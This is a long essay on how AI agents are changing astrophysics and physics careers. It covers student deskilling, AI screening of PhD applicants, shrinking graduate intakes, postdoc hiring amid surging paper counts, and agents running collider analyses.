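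In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who chose to ask for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, while those who chose not to ask solved 3.86. This difference is hard to interpret because weaker solvers may have asked more often. Most of the junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought that they learned less deeply with AI than through reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use, and asked only about larger questions such as system design. The same change among PhD students would make meetings more interesting for their supervisors, but supervisors would no longer hear the small questions that reveal what a student has not understood.

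None of these trials followed PhD students through a research project. They measured outcomes such as recall and test scores, whereas Karamanis is worried about the ability to sense that a result is wrong. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the programming and mathematics results do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. Years of reliance on agents could do more harm than an afternoon with ChatGPT, or less, because doctoral students must repeatedly explain their work and defend it before examiners.

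The finding most likely to carry over to PhD students is that good work produced with AI shows little about what its author has learned. This was the supervisor's problem with Alice and Bob, and tests without AI may solve it. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some qualified for international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The patterns were consistent with those contests admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice. A probing oral examination might similarly distinguish Alice from Bob.

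### Who would check the machines

The evidence that checking AI takes expertise is more direct. It includes the errors that Schwartz and one of the Arizona students had to find themselves. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026), a study of physics students, cites earlier work in which students used ChatGPT as a laboratory partner. Groups with a stronger background in physics, or a better understanding of language models, tended to be better able to judge its answers. The other groups were more likely to accept the answers as true. Karamanis argues that if Bob had supervised Claude in Schwartz's place, the paper would have been wrong and neither of them would have caught the errors.

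Karamanis disagrees with the common reply that better models will soon stop making such mistakes. He argues that they will only widen the range of problems an agent can handle under supervision, and that the supervisor will still need to know what the answer should look like. This prediction may prove wrong, given how quickly newer models improved on the *FrontierPhysics* projects. If agents learn to check research as well as experts do, the need for human checkers will no longer be a reason to train students, but Hogg's argument would be unaffected.

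Even if science still needs human checkers, it may not need as many students as it has now. In a field of constant size, each professor has to train only one successor over a whole career. A professor who supervises ten students, for example, could accept far fewer without the field shrinking. Hogg notes that only a small fraction of astrophysics PhDs become research astrophysicists, while most find careers in areas such as technology, finance and engineering. With fewer students, those employers would lose a source of recruits, and universities would have fewer candidates for permanent posts. If universities cut too many places, they would notice late, because a student turned away in 2026 would have been applying for permanent posts perhaps ten years later, and by then nobody could quickly train a replacement.

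Even if a department keeps all its students, deskilling could leave few of them able to judge an agent's work. Córdova Rosado, the postdoc at the Center for Astrophysics, described the extreme case to Sokol. If young astrophysicists never build their own skills, he said, science will disappear within 50 years "because nobody will know how to do anything".

### The case for letting routine work go

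Other astrophysicists think that much of the routine work is not worth defending. *Large language models are not the problem* (Peiris, 2026) argues that if a language model with no understanding of physics can replicate a scientist's contribution, the contribution was not scientific enough. Hiranya Peiris, an astronomer at Cambridge, gives examples such as running an existing program on a new dataset, or adding parameters to a model and fitting it to the same data. Peiris blames the way science rewards people. Grants and promotions depend on the number of papers, so professors recruit more students than they can mentor and hand them any passing idea, and the students learn "to execute rather than to think". On this view, the training that Trotta fears losing was already in decline before language models came into wide use.

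Peiris does not want machines to do astrophysics without people. The essay distinguishes automating astrophysics from augmenting astrophysicists by giving them better tools for their own thinking. It proposes that authors disclose their use of language models and be able to explain and defend every analysis in their papers, a standard Bob would not meet.

Peiris also concedes that intuition often develops through routine work and that some skills can't be learned any other way, but disagrees with Karamanis about whether anyone can tell which routine work teaches. Peiris asks whether a student is learning from the process or merely carrying it out, as if a good supervisor could tell. Karamanis thinks that even the student finds out only years later. The trials in which the AI's design made a difference give Peiris some support, because they suggest that a tool can take over part of a task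 and leave the instructive part to the learner. But in research, unlike in a taught exercise, often nobody knows what the learner is supposed to learn.

Cecilia Garraffo of the Center for Astrophysics puts finding the truth first. Sokol asked her about a future with fewer human discoveries like that of Muriel Mussells Seyfert, one of the women Harvard employed as "computers". Seyfert marked 431 galaxies near the centre of the Coma Cluster by hand on a glass photographic plate from 1934. Her work helped to estimate the cluster's mass, and the result supported an early proposal that the cluster contained unseen "dark matter". Garraffo replied that the work had clearly been tedious, and that astronomers should use any tool that reaches such truths faster and better. She said it would be "very narcissistic, in a way" to hide the truth so that people can feel they discovered it.

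Garraffo takes the opposite view to Hogg on why people do astrophysics, but she does not always put truth first. Her ideal is an AI just strong enough to solve hard problems, so that people still choose the questions and have the fun of working out what the answers mean. Beyond that level, she said, "we have to press the brakes".

Brenner and his fellow panellist Douglas Finkbeiner, a Harvard astronomer on leave to work at Anthropic, expect AI to create more research for people to do. According to Pattison, Finkbeiner said that every answer raises three more questions, so science may need "more people, not fewer". That would protect the number of posts, but it leaves open how a student who has never done a routine project becomes ready for an ambitious one.

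In *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026), A. R. Rao of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai is the most hopeful about research but among the least hopeful about students. Rao starts from two deliberately extreme assumptions: that astrophysicists now mostly write papers instead of doing astrophysics, and that AI can write papers but cannot do astrophysics. If both are true, AI will make the number of papers useless as a measure of success and free established researchers to return to deep questions.

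Rao offers only anecdotes for the first assumption and no proof of the second, that there is a level of quality AI will never reach. The second looks doubtful now that GPT-5.2 Pro has proposed a new general formula for gluons, which involved more than writing up a result. But if Rao is right, professors will have no incentive to spend time on novices, and people may earn their PhDs while already employed as astrophysicists. They would still write papers that AI could have written, mostly to train themselves, which implies that routine research can teach its author something even when nobody needs the result. Universities would also have to choose their future astrophysicists before those people had done much research.

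## Applicants to PhD programmes

Universities choose most PhD students before they have done much research. If AI reduces professors' need for students, applicants will probably be affected first, because a department can admit fewer students without dismissing anyone or breaking a promise of funding.

Budget cuts work in the same way. Holden Thorp, a former chancellor of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, told Axios that graduate stipends at a private university are "a kind of discretionary expense" (*Grad school cuts are shrinking Ph.D. enrollment at Duke*, 2025). He said they are among the first things to go when a university loses grants.

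A smaller intake can also go unnoticed for years. *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from the US National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES), reports that 9.9% fewer people began full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health in 2025 than in 2024. Yet the total number of doctoral students rose to about 315,100, the highest in the survey's history according to *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026). The larger groups admitted in earlier years were still working on their degrees.

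### Screening applicants with AI

According to *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten*, the lead professor in Princeton was already using AI to help screen graduate applicants, though not to make the decisions. The professor judged the result the best of their career because it was faster, more accurate and more reliable. The Institute awards no degrees, and the essay doesn't specify which programme the applicants wanted to join.

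The professor could judge the AI's speed immediately, but accuracy is much harder to judge. It takes years to find out whether a student becomes a good scientist, and nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done if admitted. The professor may have meant that the AI's assessments agreed with the professor's own reading of the files. That would be useful, but an AI that agrees with an experienced reader may also repeat that reader's mistakes.

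A published trial gives the professor some support. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a tool that scored applicants to an undergraduate research programme on passion, clarity of purpose and resilience, and explained each score. It replaced a team of human graders, but the programme's coordinator still drew up the shortlist. The developers found the tool useful for a first sort, though its reliability varied with the version of the model and the quality of the application. These observations were preliminary, and after one use it was too early to tell whether the tool had favoured people who would do good research.

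*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on student selection in which the size of the bias, and even its direction, differed substantially between model versions. Departments admit students once a year and may be using a new model each time, so a department that tested its tool for bias one year would have to test it again the next.

*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) reports that language models treated college applicants differently depending on their socioeconomic background. Reading the model's explanation may not reveal this kind of bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for biases that models leave out of their written reasoning. In one task, a model plays an experienced admissions officer who admits or rejects applicants, and the researchers prepare pairs of applications that differ in a single feature. Departments rarely have such pairs. Leaving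 the final decision to a professor is only a partial safeguard, because a professor who reads only the files that the AI ranks highly will never see a good applicant whom it ranked low.

Prestige can also influence a model. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), models reviewed the same papers under a senior scientist's name and under an undergraduate's. The ratings were usually the same, but when they differed, the senior name mostly did better. In the most lopsided result, Mistral Small 22B rated the senior version higher for 44.4% of one set of papers and the undergraduate version higher for none. Llama 3.1 70B rarely rated the two versions differently. Both are fairly small open models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Nearly all PhD applicants are junior, so this bias would not separate them directly, but a model that favours senior names might also favour an applicant with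 a famous referee. Famous names can sway human committees too, so the lead professor may be right that AI improved on the old process.

### What to select for

*The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* asks how professors should choose students if coding, mathematics and other technical skills may be worth little in five years. A PhD takes about that long, so departments have to guess now what science will need when their new students finish.

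The essay suggests that scientists will increasingly need the skills of a manager, such as breaking problems into pieces that a model can handle, staying patient when it repeats a mistake, and setting up chains of agents. A transcript is little evidence of these skills, and some may soon matter less, since better models should require less patience. In the projects that Schwartz and the Arizona students attempted, somebody still had to understand the physics well enough to notice that the AI was wrong. Good marks in physics and mathematics could therefore remain a reason to admit someone even if an agent will do most of the calculations.

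Kipping said he would probably not work with a student who refused on principle to use AI, which he compared to refusing to use the internet or to write code at all. This preference is understandable in a supervisor, since such a student might take months over something that others finish in a week. It would be harder to defend as an admissions rule, because the lead professor acknowledged several of the ethical objections a student might raise, and the trials of learning with AI suggest that beginners may sometimes learn more without it. Kipping was describing his own choice of students, and the essay mentions no department that has adopted such a rule.

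### The decline in places

American physics departments have already cut their intakes. Mulvey and Owens (2026), in *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions*, report figures from the American Institute of Physics' annual survey of departments. First-year enrolment at departments that award PhDs fell by 270 students, or 8%, in autumn 2025. Apart from the pandemic year of 2020, this was the largest annual decline since 1994. The number of American students fell by 5% and the number of international students by 11%.

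AI probably caused little of this. Departments had made most of their admissions decisions by spring 2025, and Schwartz, who is more impressed by the models than most physicists are, judged that they did not reach the level of a first-year student until that August.

The departments gave other reasons. In AIP's *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025), 30% of graduate physics programmes said they had planned a smaller intake. Of these, over half cited lost or uncertain federal funding, about 40% cited limits set by their university, and about a quarter cited something else. Even if everyone in that last group had meant AI, which is very unlikely, AI would have been a reason for a smaller intake at only 7% or 8% of all programmes.

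Visa problems reduced the numbers further. The Trump administration paused new student visa interviews in May 2025, which created a long backlog. AIP found that 54% of programmes had at least one student who accepted a place but did not enrol. Most of those programmes were missing international students, mainly because of visa problems. AIP had no earlier figures for comparison, so some of these absences may be normal.

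For autumn 2026, Mulvey and Owens surveyed 81 physics and astronomy departments that award PhDs. More than 60% had received fewer international applications, and 55% had made fewer offers to international students. Similar shares of departments had made more, fewer and about the same number of offers to American students. One department head wrote that international applications had fallen by over 30% and that the department was also making fewer offers because of its research budget. Another expected a 10% cut in the teaching budget to shrink the graduate programme by the same proportion.

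Across all subjects, the decline in offers was steeper. *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, by Miller and Smith of the Association of American Universities, reports that 55 of the major research universities in the association accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. International applications fell by 21%. Applications from Americans rose by 3%, but the universities accepted fewer Americans as well.

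### Grants, visas or AI

Visa restrictions can explain a decline in students from abroad, but they can't directly explain why universities accepted fewer Americans even though more had applied. Miller and Smith blame unpredictable federal funding. Some universities now let a department admit a student only if it already has the money to support them, and students who have lost their grants are staying longer on university funds that would otherwise have paid for new students. The association has an interest in this explanation, because its members depend on federal grants. The admissions figures would look much the same if professors were replacing students with agents.

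The funding cuts fell unevenly across subjects. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by early September 2026, NSF had awarded over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years. Astronomy grants were down by half compared with the average for 2021 to 2024, while physics grants were down by about 13%. NSF also expects to award far fewer graduate fellowships in 2027, according to *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (Zhang, 2026).

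Departments also have to plan for cuts that Congress may reject, because they expect to support a student for five or six years. 周 (2026) reports in *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*, an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, that NSF's budget fell by only 0.9% in 2026, but that the administration has proposed cutting it by 54.7% in 2027.

The split between American and foreign students is the best evidence on how much visas matter. About 5,100 fewer people began doctorates in science, engineering and health in 2025, and temporary visa holders accounted for about three-quarters of the decline. AI alone would not produce such a lopsided decline, because an agent that can do a student's project can do it whatever the student's nationality. Money may account for part of the imbalance, since a department short of funds may cut its foreign intake first. In the Council of Graduate Schools' *2026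 International Flash Survey Brief* (2026), universities reported that applicants had turned down offers because of concerns about visas.

In April 2025, heads of physics and astronomy departments told AIP that they expected first-year numbers to fall by 25% at private universities but only 7% at public ones. AI does not easily explain this gap, because professors at both kinds of university can buy the same AI subscriptions. The gap fits Thorp's point about stipends, although the forecast of a 13% fall overall proved too pessimistic for physics.

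AI could also reduce intakes by discouraging people from applying, but there is little sign of this among American physicists and astronomers. About half the departments that Mulvey and Owens surveyed saw little change in American applications, and the rest split roughly evenly between increases and decreases. The pool of potential applicants is growing. Physics bachelor's degrees rose by 4% to 8,108 in 2024–25 (Mulvey, 2026, *Roster of Physics Departments with Enrollment and Degree Data, 2025*), and astronomy degrees reached a record 1,065 (Mulvey, 2026, *Roster of Astronomy Departments with Enrollment and Degree Data, 2025*).

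Graduate enrolment in computer science fell by 10.4% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), while doctoral enrolment across all subjects barely changed. Fear of AI may be one reason for the fall, but the computer science figure includes master's students, and the number coming from abroad had already dropped sharply.

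### Has any department blamed AI?

No physics or astronomy department appears to have publicly cited AI as a reason for admitting fewer students. The comments from department heads that Mulvey and Owens summarise are mostly about visas, budgets and limits on enrolment, and AI is not among the main themes. This is only moderate evidence, because the survey was about funding and visas and may have steered the answers towards those subjects.

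Universities that announced large cuts have also cited money. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Graduate School will limit enrollment* attributes Yale's smaller intake to tighter budgets. The University of Washington's astronomy department suspended PhD admissions for a year, according to Axios' *The shrinking future of Ph.D.s* (2025). In the same article, Julie Posselt, who studies higher education at the University of Southern California, said the cuts had accelerated an existing trend. Some people welcome smaller intakes for reasons unrelated to AI. Snider (2026), in *Harvard’s slashing of PhD numbers is long overdue*, argues that universities admit too many PhD students for the number of academic jobs.

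One department's numbers are weak evidence either way. Physics Today's *Funding uncertainties muddle graduate admissions* reports that the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had planned since before the 2024 election to shrink its physics intake from an unusually large 75 to the normal 45 to 50. It cut its offers by about a third, but 78 people accepted.

Professors may also be reluctant to mention AI. Martínez-Galarza, of the Center for Astrophysics, told Sokol that he could turn much of what he discusses with students into a prompt and get the results much faster. He had not wanted to say so the day before because students were in the room. He doubted that he wanted to work that way, but a professor who did could choose not to ask for a new student, and the department would record the smaller intake without the reason for it.

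A professor who loses the grant money for a student may try an agent instead, and may not go back to hiring a student when the money returns. Most departments in the 2026 survey planned to make about as many offers for 2027 as they had for 2026, which for international students means staying at the reduced level. Uncertainty about funding and visas is enough to explain that plan. If funding and access to visas recover but intakes do not, AI will become a more plausible explanation.

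## Postdocs and other researchers on short contracts

The main argument for keeping PhD places is that students are there to learn. It applies less to postdocs, who have finished their formal training and whom professors mostly hire to get research done. If an agent could do the same research, as Schwartz expects by about March 2027, many professors would have little reason to pay a postdoc to do it. Postdocs are at risk even if this forecast is wrong, because they have to find a new job every few years, largely on the strength of their papers, and AI is making papers much easier to produce.

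### How postdocs compete for permanent jobs

*So you want to be a professional astronomer!* (2008), a career guide, divides postdoc positions into "named" and "unnamed". A named position is typically a fellowship, which a candidate wins with their own research proposal. In an unnamed one, the postdoc usually works on a project for which a professor already has a grant. Both kinds of postdoc later apply for permanent jobs with a publication list, a research plan and letters of reference. Hiring committees look at how many papers a candidate has led and how often other researchers cite them. Since universities often choose new staff many months before the job starts, a postdoc on a three-year contract may have only about two years to produce the papers that committees will judge.

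Astronomy postdocs had poor odds of getting a permanent job long before AI. *The Production Rate and Employment of Ph.D. Astronomers* (2007) found that the American Astronomical Society's Job Register advertised more than one postdoc for each new American PhD, but only about one faculty post for every two. *Astronomy job crisis* (2015) reported that the Register listed 60 to 75 permanent posts a year, and that a single junior faculty job could attract 200 or more applicants. In Britain, about one in five astronomy PhDs reaches a stable academic career, according to *Legacy of the First Workshop on Gravitational Wave Astrophysics* (2021). About half choose to leave academia, so between a third and two-fifths of those who want such a career get one.

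### Why cheap papers hurt newcomers most

A committee with 200 applications cannot study them all closely. Sokol explains that scientists have treated fast publication and many citations as a proxy for quality. In *How Will We Judge?*, a blog post about hiring in theoretical computer science, Fortnow (2026) repeats the complaint that "Deans can't read but they can count." Counting papers and citations works only if weak candidates find it hard to build a strong record.

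Good applicants can lose their advantage without getting any worse if AI agents help other applicants produce long publication lists. In an invented example, 100 people apply for a post and 20 of them are outstanding. Before AI, 16 of the outstanding applicants and 8 of the other 80 have long lists. A committee that interviews everyone with a long list sees 24 people, two-thirds of them outstanding. If agents allow all 20 outstanding applicants and 48 of the others to produce long lists, the committee has 68 people to interview, and only 29% are outstanding.

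A committee in this position is likely to rely on what it already knows, such as the reputation of a candidate's supervisor or university. Tenured professors have years of papers from before agents existed and colleagues who know their work, but a postdoc from a little-known department may have neither. Natalie Hogg, a cosmologist at Cambridge, wrote in February that language models were forcing astronomers to admit that they "do not do well at assessing" themselves and their peers. Counting papers did give unknown scientists a way to compete with people who had famous supervisors, though she may be right that it was always a poor measure.

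The other parts of an application are losing value too. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared one-page plans that researchers and three AI models from mid-2025 wrote for the same eight projects. Four human reviewers, who were not told who had written each plan, gave the two groups similar ratings overall. A competent plan is therefore now weak evidence that an applicant knows how to plan research. The reviewers could still tell which plans came from AI every time, so a committee could choose to penalise them. Experts had supplied the project ideas, and thinking of a good project may remain a useful test of a candidate.

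Reference letters have a similar problem. Fortnow says computer scientists tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying, so readers already have to work out what the praise means. Many letters now seem to be AI-written, which makes this harder. One reader commented that they would ignore such a letter and assume the referee did not think much of the candidate, which would punish the candidate for the referee's decision to use AI.

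### The growth in papers

The DEV Community essay on Kipping's podcast predicts that heavy users of AI will triple or quadruple their output of papers. Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the AAS journals, told Sokol in spring 2026 that submissions had surged since language models became popular and that reviewers had become harder to find. He said much of the increase from established astronomers had since levelled off, but submissions from outside the known community were still rising. His account includes no figures, but if it is right, professional astronomers had not yet begun to triple their output, although agents have improved since then.

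Vishniac fears that low-quality papers will "strangle the system" and force journals into "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping". That would harm authors whom editors do not recognise, including some postdocs. Quality is also becoming harder to judge. In March, an AAS journal accepted a paper on a distant radio source by a 20-year-old working alone in Chennai. According to the author's blog post, an AI pipeline had conceived the study, carried it out and written it up. The journal later rejected the paper because the author had not disclosed AI's role. This is one self-reported case, but it suggests that a paper can pass peer review without showing what its author can do.

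Physicists and astronomers usually also post their papers on arXiv, a server for research that has not yet been peer reviewed. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris says AI is helping to drive the increase, and telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, blames it for most of the growth. These totals cover many subjects, so they are weak evidence about astronomy alone. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, according to Avasthi (2026).

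On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month. This was 4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. The rise might have been larger without the limit, and one month is too short to judge its effect.

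But the limit is unlikely to affect many astronomers. It allows 24 papers a year, while the average academic astronomer in Britain produced 4.4, according to the 2008 career guide. A postdoc could triple that output and still be well within the limit. The rule may help arXiv's moderators, but it will not make papers scarce enough for hiring committees to rely on them as they used to.

The few people the limit affects are more likely to work alone. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi points out that rejected papers count towards the total, so one rejection uses up half of a lone author's monthly allowance. Avasthi also objects that the rule makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have.

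CERN Courier (2026) reports that researchers who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv, such as citations to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension. This could damage a postdoc's career far more than a tenured professor's, because a year may be a third of the postdoc's contract and may include the months when permanent jobs are open.

### How hiring might change

In 2026, a group of theoretical computer scientists proposed two hiring rules, which Fortnow quotes with approval. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands those works, for example through a blackboard talk or a more mathematical interview.

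The limit of three removes most of the reason to produce papers in bulk, and the test makes it risky for candidates to submit work they do not understand. But the cut-off date favours older candidates. Somebody who finished a PhD in 2023 can show a committee everything from before July 2026, while somebody who started one in autumn 2026 will never be able to show more than three works. This may be a fair way to weigh the evidence, since a committee can learn more about an author from an older paper, but the two candidates may be competing for the same job.

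Many European institutions already use a similar rule, according to Huiberts in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*. Applicants attach three papers, and the committee judges their past work on those. The German and Dutch research funders also consider only a few publications, while the European Research Council accepts up to ten. Huiberts argues that early-career researchers in such a system care only about their best three papers, because a fourth would not count. The practice is far from universal, though. Every hiring committee Huiberts served on used it, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.

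Even under this rule, 200 applicants with three papers each would give a committee 600 papers to read, which would take fifteen full working weeks at an hour per paper. Committees will therefore test understanding only among shortlisted applicants, and will still need a quicker way to choose the shortlist. When Fortnow was a department chair, he asked each candidate for a single paper, and even then people may not always have read it.

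Fortnow suggests that AI could read every application more thoroughly than professors do, especially those from candidates at universities the committee knows less well. This could help the least-known postdocs. However, when Liu and colleagues asked two newer models to rate their project plans, both scored the AI-written plans about one point higher on a five-point scale than the human-written ones. A department that screened applications this way might reward candidates for letting a model write their plans.

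Postdocs also need to know soon which kinds of work will count, because they are choosing their projects now. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, asks hiring committees to state in this year's job adverts which activities they expect to remain valuable as AI improves, and to weigh those activities heavily. Harlev is a PhD student in applied mathematics, where AI has advanced especially fast. Committees may find it hard to promise this, because they cannot predict what AI will be able to do by the time a new professor comes up for tenure.

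Astronomers have so far discussed how to use AI more than how to hire. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) argues that no single policy suits every astronomy group, because AI can make researchers more productive while eroding their expertise. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, which the astrophysicist David Spergel co-wrote, calls for institutions to reorganise around verification and accountability. Peiris's proposal that authors be able to defend every analysis in their papers is similar to the computer scientists' second rule, but it concerns publication rather than hiring.

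Rao goes further and proposes a replacement for counting papers. AI would rate each paper from 1 to 10, and readers would add signed reviews, whose quality would also be recorded. Over time each astrophysicist would acquire a rating, like a chess player's. If AI could write papers up to level 5, only papers above that level would help a career much. But postdocs might hesitate to criticise a senior scientist under their own names, and an AI judge might share the preference for AI-written text that Liu and colleagues found.

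### Whether professors will still want postdocs

Better hiring rules would not help if professors stopped employing postdocs. Rao predicts that postdoc work will most likely "cease to exist" as a profession. In Rao's account, professors hire postdocs for routine tasks, and postdocs accept poor prospects in the hope of a permanent post. Rao compares them to the foot soldiers of a Chicago gang in the book *Freakonomics*, who accepted low pay and great risk for a chance to become leaders. Once AI does the routine tasks, neither professors nor postdocs have a reason to continue the arrangement. Young astrophysicists would instead get their experience in junior tenure-track posts, which become permanent if they do well.

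The evidence for this is weak. Rao cites a paper by Nicholas White on Cygnus X-3, a double-star system that emits X-rays. Such papers usually have several authors, with students and postdocs doing the laborious calculations, but White wrote this one alone and acknowledged help from ChatGPT and Gemini. The acknowledgement covers only editing and formatting, so it does not show that AI did a postdoc's work.

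Universities would also have to hire faculty much earlier in their careers than they do now. In a census of American astronomy departments, described in slides published by the National Academies, 56% of recently hired faculty had earned their PhDs more than five years before being hired. About 37% had worked as postdocs and 29% as research scientists. A university that hired people straight from a PhD would have less evidence about them, and much of it would be papers that AI might have written.

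Postdocs hired for a professor's funded project seem more exposed than those on fellowships. The professor has already defined much of the work, and agents do best when somebody has set the problem. A fellowship pays a scientist to pursue their own ideas, so an agent is a less obvious substitute.

### What postdocs say

Rodrigo Córdova Rosado of the Center for Astrophysics uses agents enthusiastically but is also afraid of them. He told Sokol that he had used Claude to write a new textbook on general relativity from the best existing ones in about two hours, and was now checking it for errors. He compared AI to a wave that would drown anyone who did not surf it. Pattison reports that on the Harvard panel in April, he called AI "an atomic bomb" and said that the tools were "hacking at the foundations of empirical science". He worried about deskilling among younger people.

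The image of the wave describes a postdoc's position well. If all postdocs use agents to write three times as many papers, their ranking may hardly change, and universities will not create more permanent jobs in response. But a postdoc who doesn't use agents while the others do will look unproductive. Karamanis, the Berkeley postdoc, worries mainly about students, who are more at risk of deskilling than postdocs.

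Two postdocs who have spoken publicly cannot represent a whole profession, and those who fear for their jobs may keep quiet. Vishniac called the situation for young scientists "nightmarish", but Sokol reports the remark while discussing American funding cuts and visa threats as well as AI.

### Have openings fallen?

The available counts of astronomy jobs end too early to show whether agentic AI has affected them. *Astronomy Jobs on the Rebound* (Principe, Bostroem and colleagues, 2022) found that adverts in the AAS Job Register fell sharply in 2020 because of the pandemic and returned to their earlier level in 2021. The census in the National Academies slides estimates that American astronomy departments had the equivalent of 700 full-time faculty in 2014 and 800 in 2024. Its organisers were still collecting the figures for 2026.

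Newer figures for chemistry show a steep fall. *The 2026 Chemistry Faculty Jobs List* (Chemjobber, 2025) counted 271 research and teaching posts by late October 2025, down from 368 at about the same point in 2024 and 384 in 2023. AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the 26% drop in the last year, because American universities were losing federal grants and agents could not yet do much research unsupervised.

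In linguistics, the decline in openings began about ten years ago, well before ChatGPT. Deal (2026) counted professor-track adverts from July to mid-November in *Job market update, fall 2026* and found slightly more than in 2025, though it was still the third-worst start to an academic year on record. If AI were driving the decline, openings should have fallen further in 2026 as the agents improved. Changes in university budgets could have hidden such an effect, but there is no evidence from either field that AI has reduced the number of posts.

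However, AI has influenced which posts universities advertise. Gerstein and Mahajan (2026), in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*, report that Harvard's science departments began at least five searches for people who will apply AI to their work, despite a hiring freeze. The dean of science, David Johnston, had told department chairs in March that themed searches were their "only opportunity" to hire within the next year. These searches give postdocs who work with AI a chance at a permanent job when Harvard has few others to offer.

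## Researchers who mainly write software

The lead professor opened the Princeton discussion by claiming that AI now far surpasses human coders. This applies most directly to researchers who mostly produce software that other people use to write papers. These researchers also have fewer papers of their own for a hiring committee to read.

The best known of these researchers write simulation codes, and some of them were at the Princeton meeting. They are usually astrophysicists. The code Enzo follows gas across a grid and makes the grid finer wherever matter collects, while Gadget represents matter as particles. The Illustris team ran its galaxy-formation simulations with Arepo, a code whose mesh moves with the gas. Other astronomers build pipelines, the chains of programs that turn a telescope's raw signals into calibrated images, spectra and catalogues. Research software engineers may work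 on simulation codes or pipelines, and they also write many smaller programs for scientists who have already decided what they need.

Writing code is only part of this work. Abacus, another cosmological simulation code, calculates the gravitational pull on every particle in a model universe. A billion particles form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, far too many to add up one at a time. Abacus therefore divides space into cells, adds up the pulls from nearby cells exactly and approximates the rest. Its developers had to choose that approximation, program it, and check it against a slow but very precise method called Ewald summation. They also have to keep the code running on new computers and answer users' questions.

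| Task | In a code like Abacus | What agents do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the physics | Deciding which forces and approximations to include | Follow published practice well; unreliable at devising new approaches |
| Writing the code | Turning equations into a fast program | Write most routine code; often get part of an unfamiliar method wrong |
| Testing | Comparing the forces with a precise calculation | Run tests quickly once somebody names them; miss subtle faults |
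| Maintaining | Adapting the code to new machines and libraries | Translate old code and fix bugs; tend to patch around a problem |
| Supporting users | Explaining options and warning against misuse | Answer routine questions about syntax and libraries |

### Particle physics without a human coder

The fullest demonstration of agents doing scientific programming comes from particle physics. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, had Claude Code carry out whole analyses of archived collider data. Such an analysis can occupy most of a PhD student's or postdoc's time and takes thousands of lines of code, most of it similar to code colleagues have already written for dozens of other analyses.

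The group, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used data from three experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory: ALEPH and DELPHI, which recorded collisions between electrons and positrons in the 1990s, and CMS at the Large Hadron Collider. Each analysis began with a prompt of a few sentences that gave the quantity to measure and the location of the data. The agents also had a written guide to how such analyses normally proceed, a list of required software packages and, for ALEPH, a searchable library of earlier papers.

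An agent read two or three similar published analyses and chose a strategy. It then explored the data, wrote code to pick out the relevant collisions, and estimated how many of them came from other processes that look like the one of interest. Next it worked out the uncertainties and tested the statistical fit on simulated data. Other agents wrote up the results in a long technical note.

Particle physicists usually hide the data that contain the answer until they have fixed their method, so that they cannot steer towards the result they expect. The agents had to follow the same rule. After their tests on simulated data, they ran the analysis on a random 10% of the hidden data, and then the system stopped while a person read a summary and decided whether to approve the analysis, request changes or end it. The agents needed no other human decision, and nobody intervened before this point.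 People spent time on review and revision afterwards, according to the project's logs.

Up to six agents reviewed the work at each stage, and another decided whether it could go ahead. One reviewer assessed the physics without seeing the guide or any earlier comments, as an outside referee would. Another ran automatic checks for impossible results, such as negative numbers of collisions or a detector efficiency above 100%, and the deciding agent could not overrule those checks.

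Moreno and colleagues report results from six analyses of ALEPH and CMS data by agents running Claude Opus 4.8. They leave out the numbers from four DELPHI analyses, which were earlier runs with an older model. Of the nine numbers from the six analyses that physicists could compare with published values, eight agreed to within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson (a particle that carries the weak nuclear force), was 3.4 standard deviations too low. In their note, the agents traced the error to an imperfect correction for collisions that the selection had missed.

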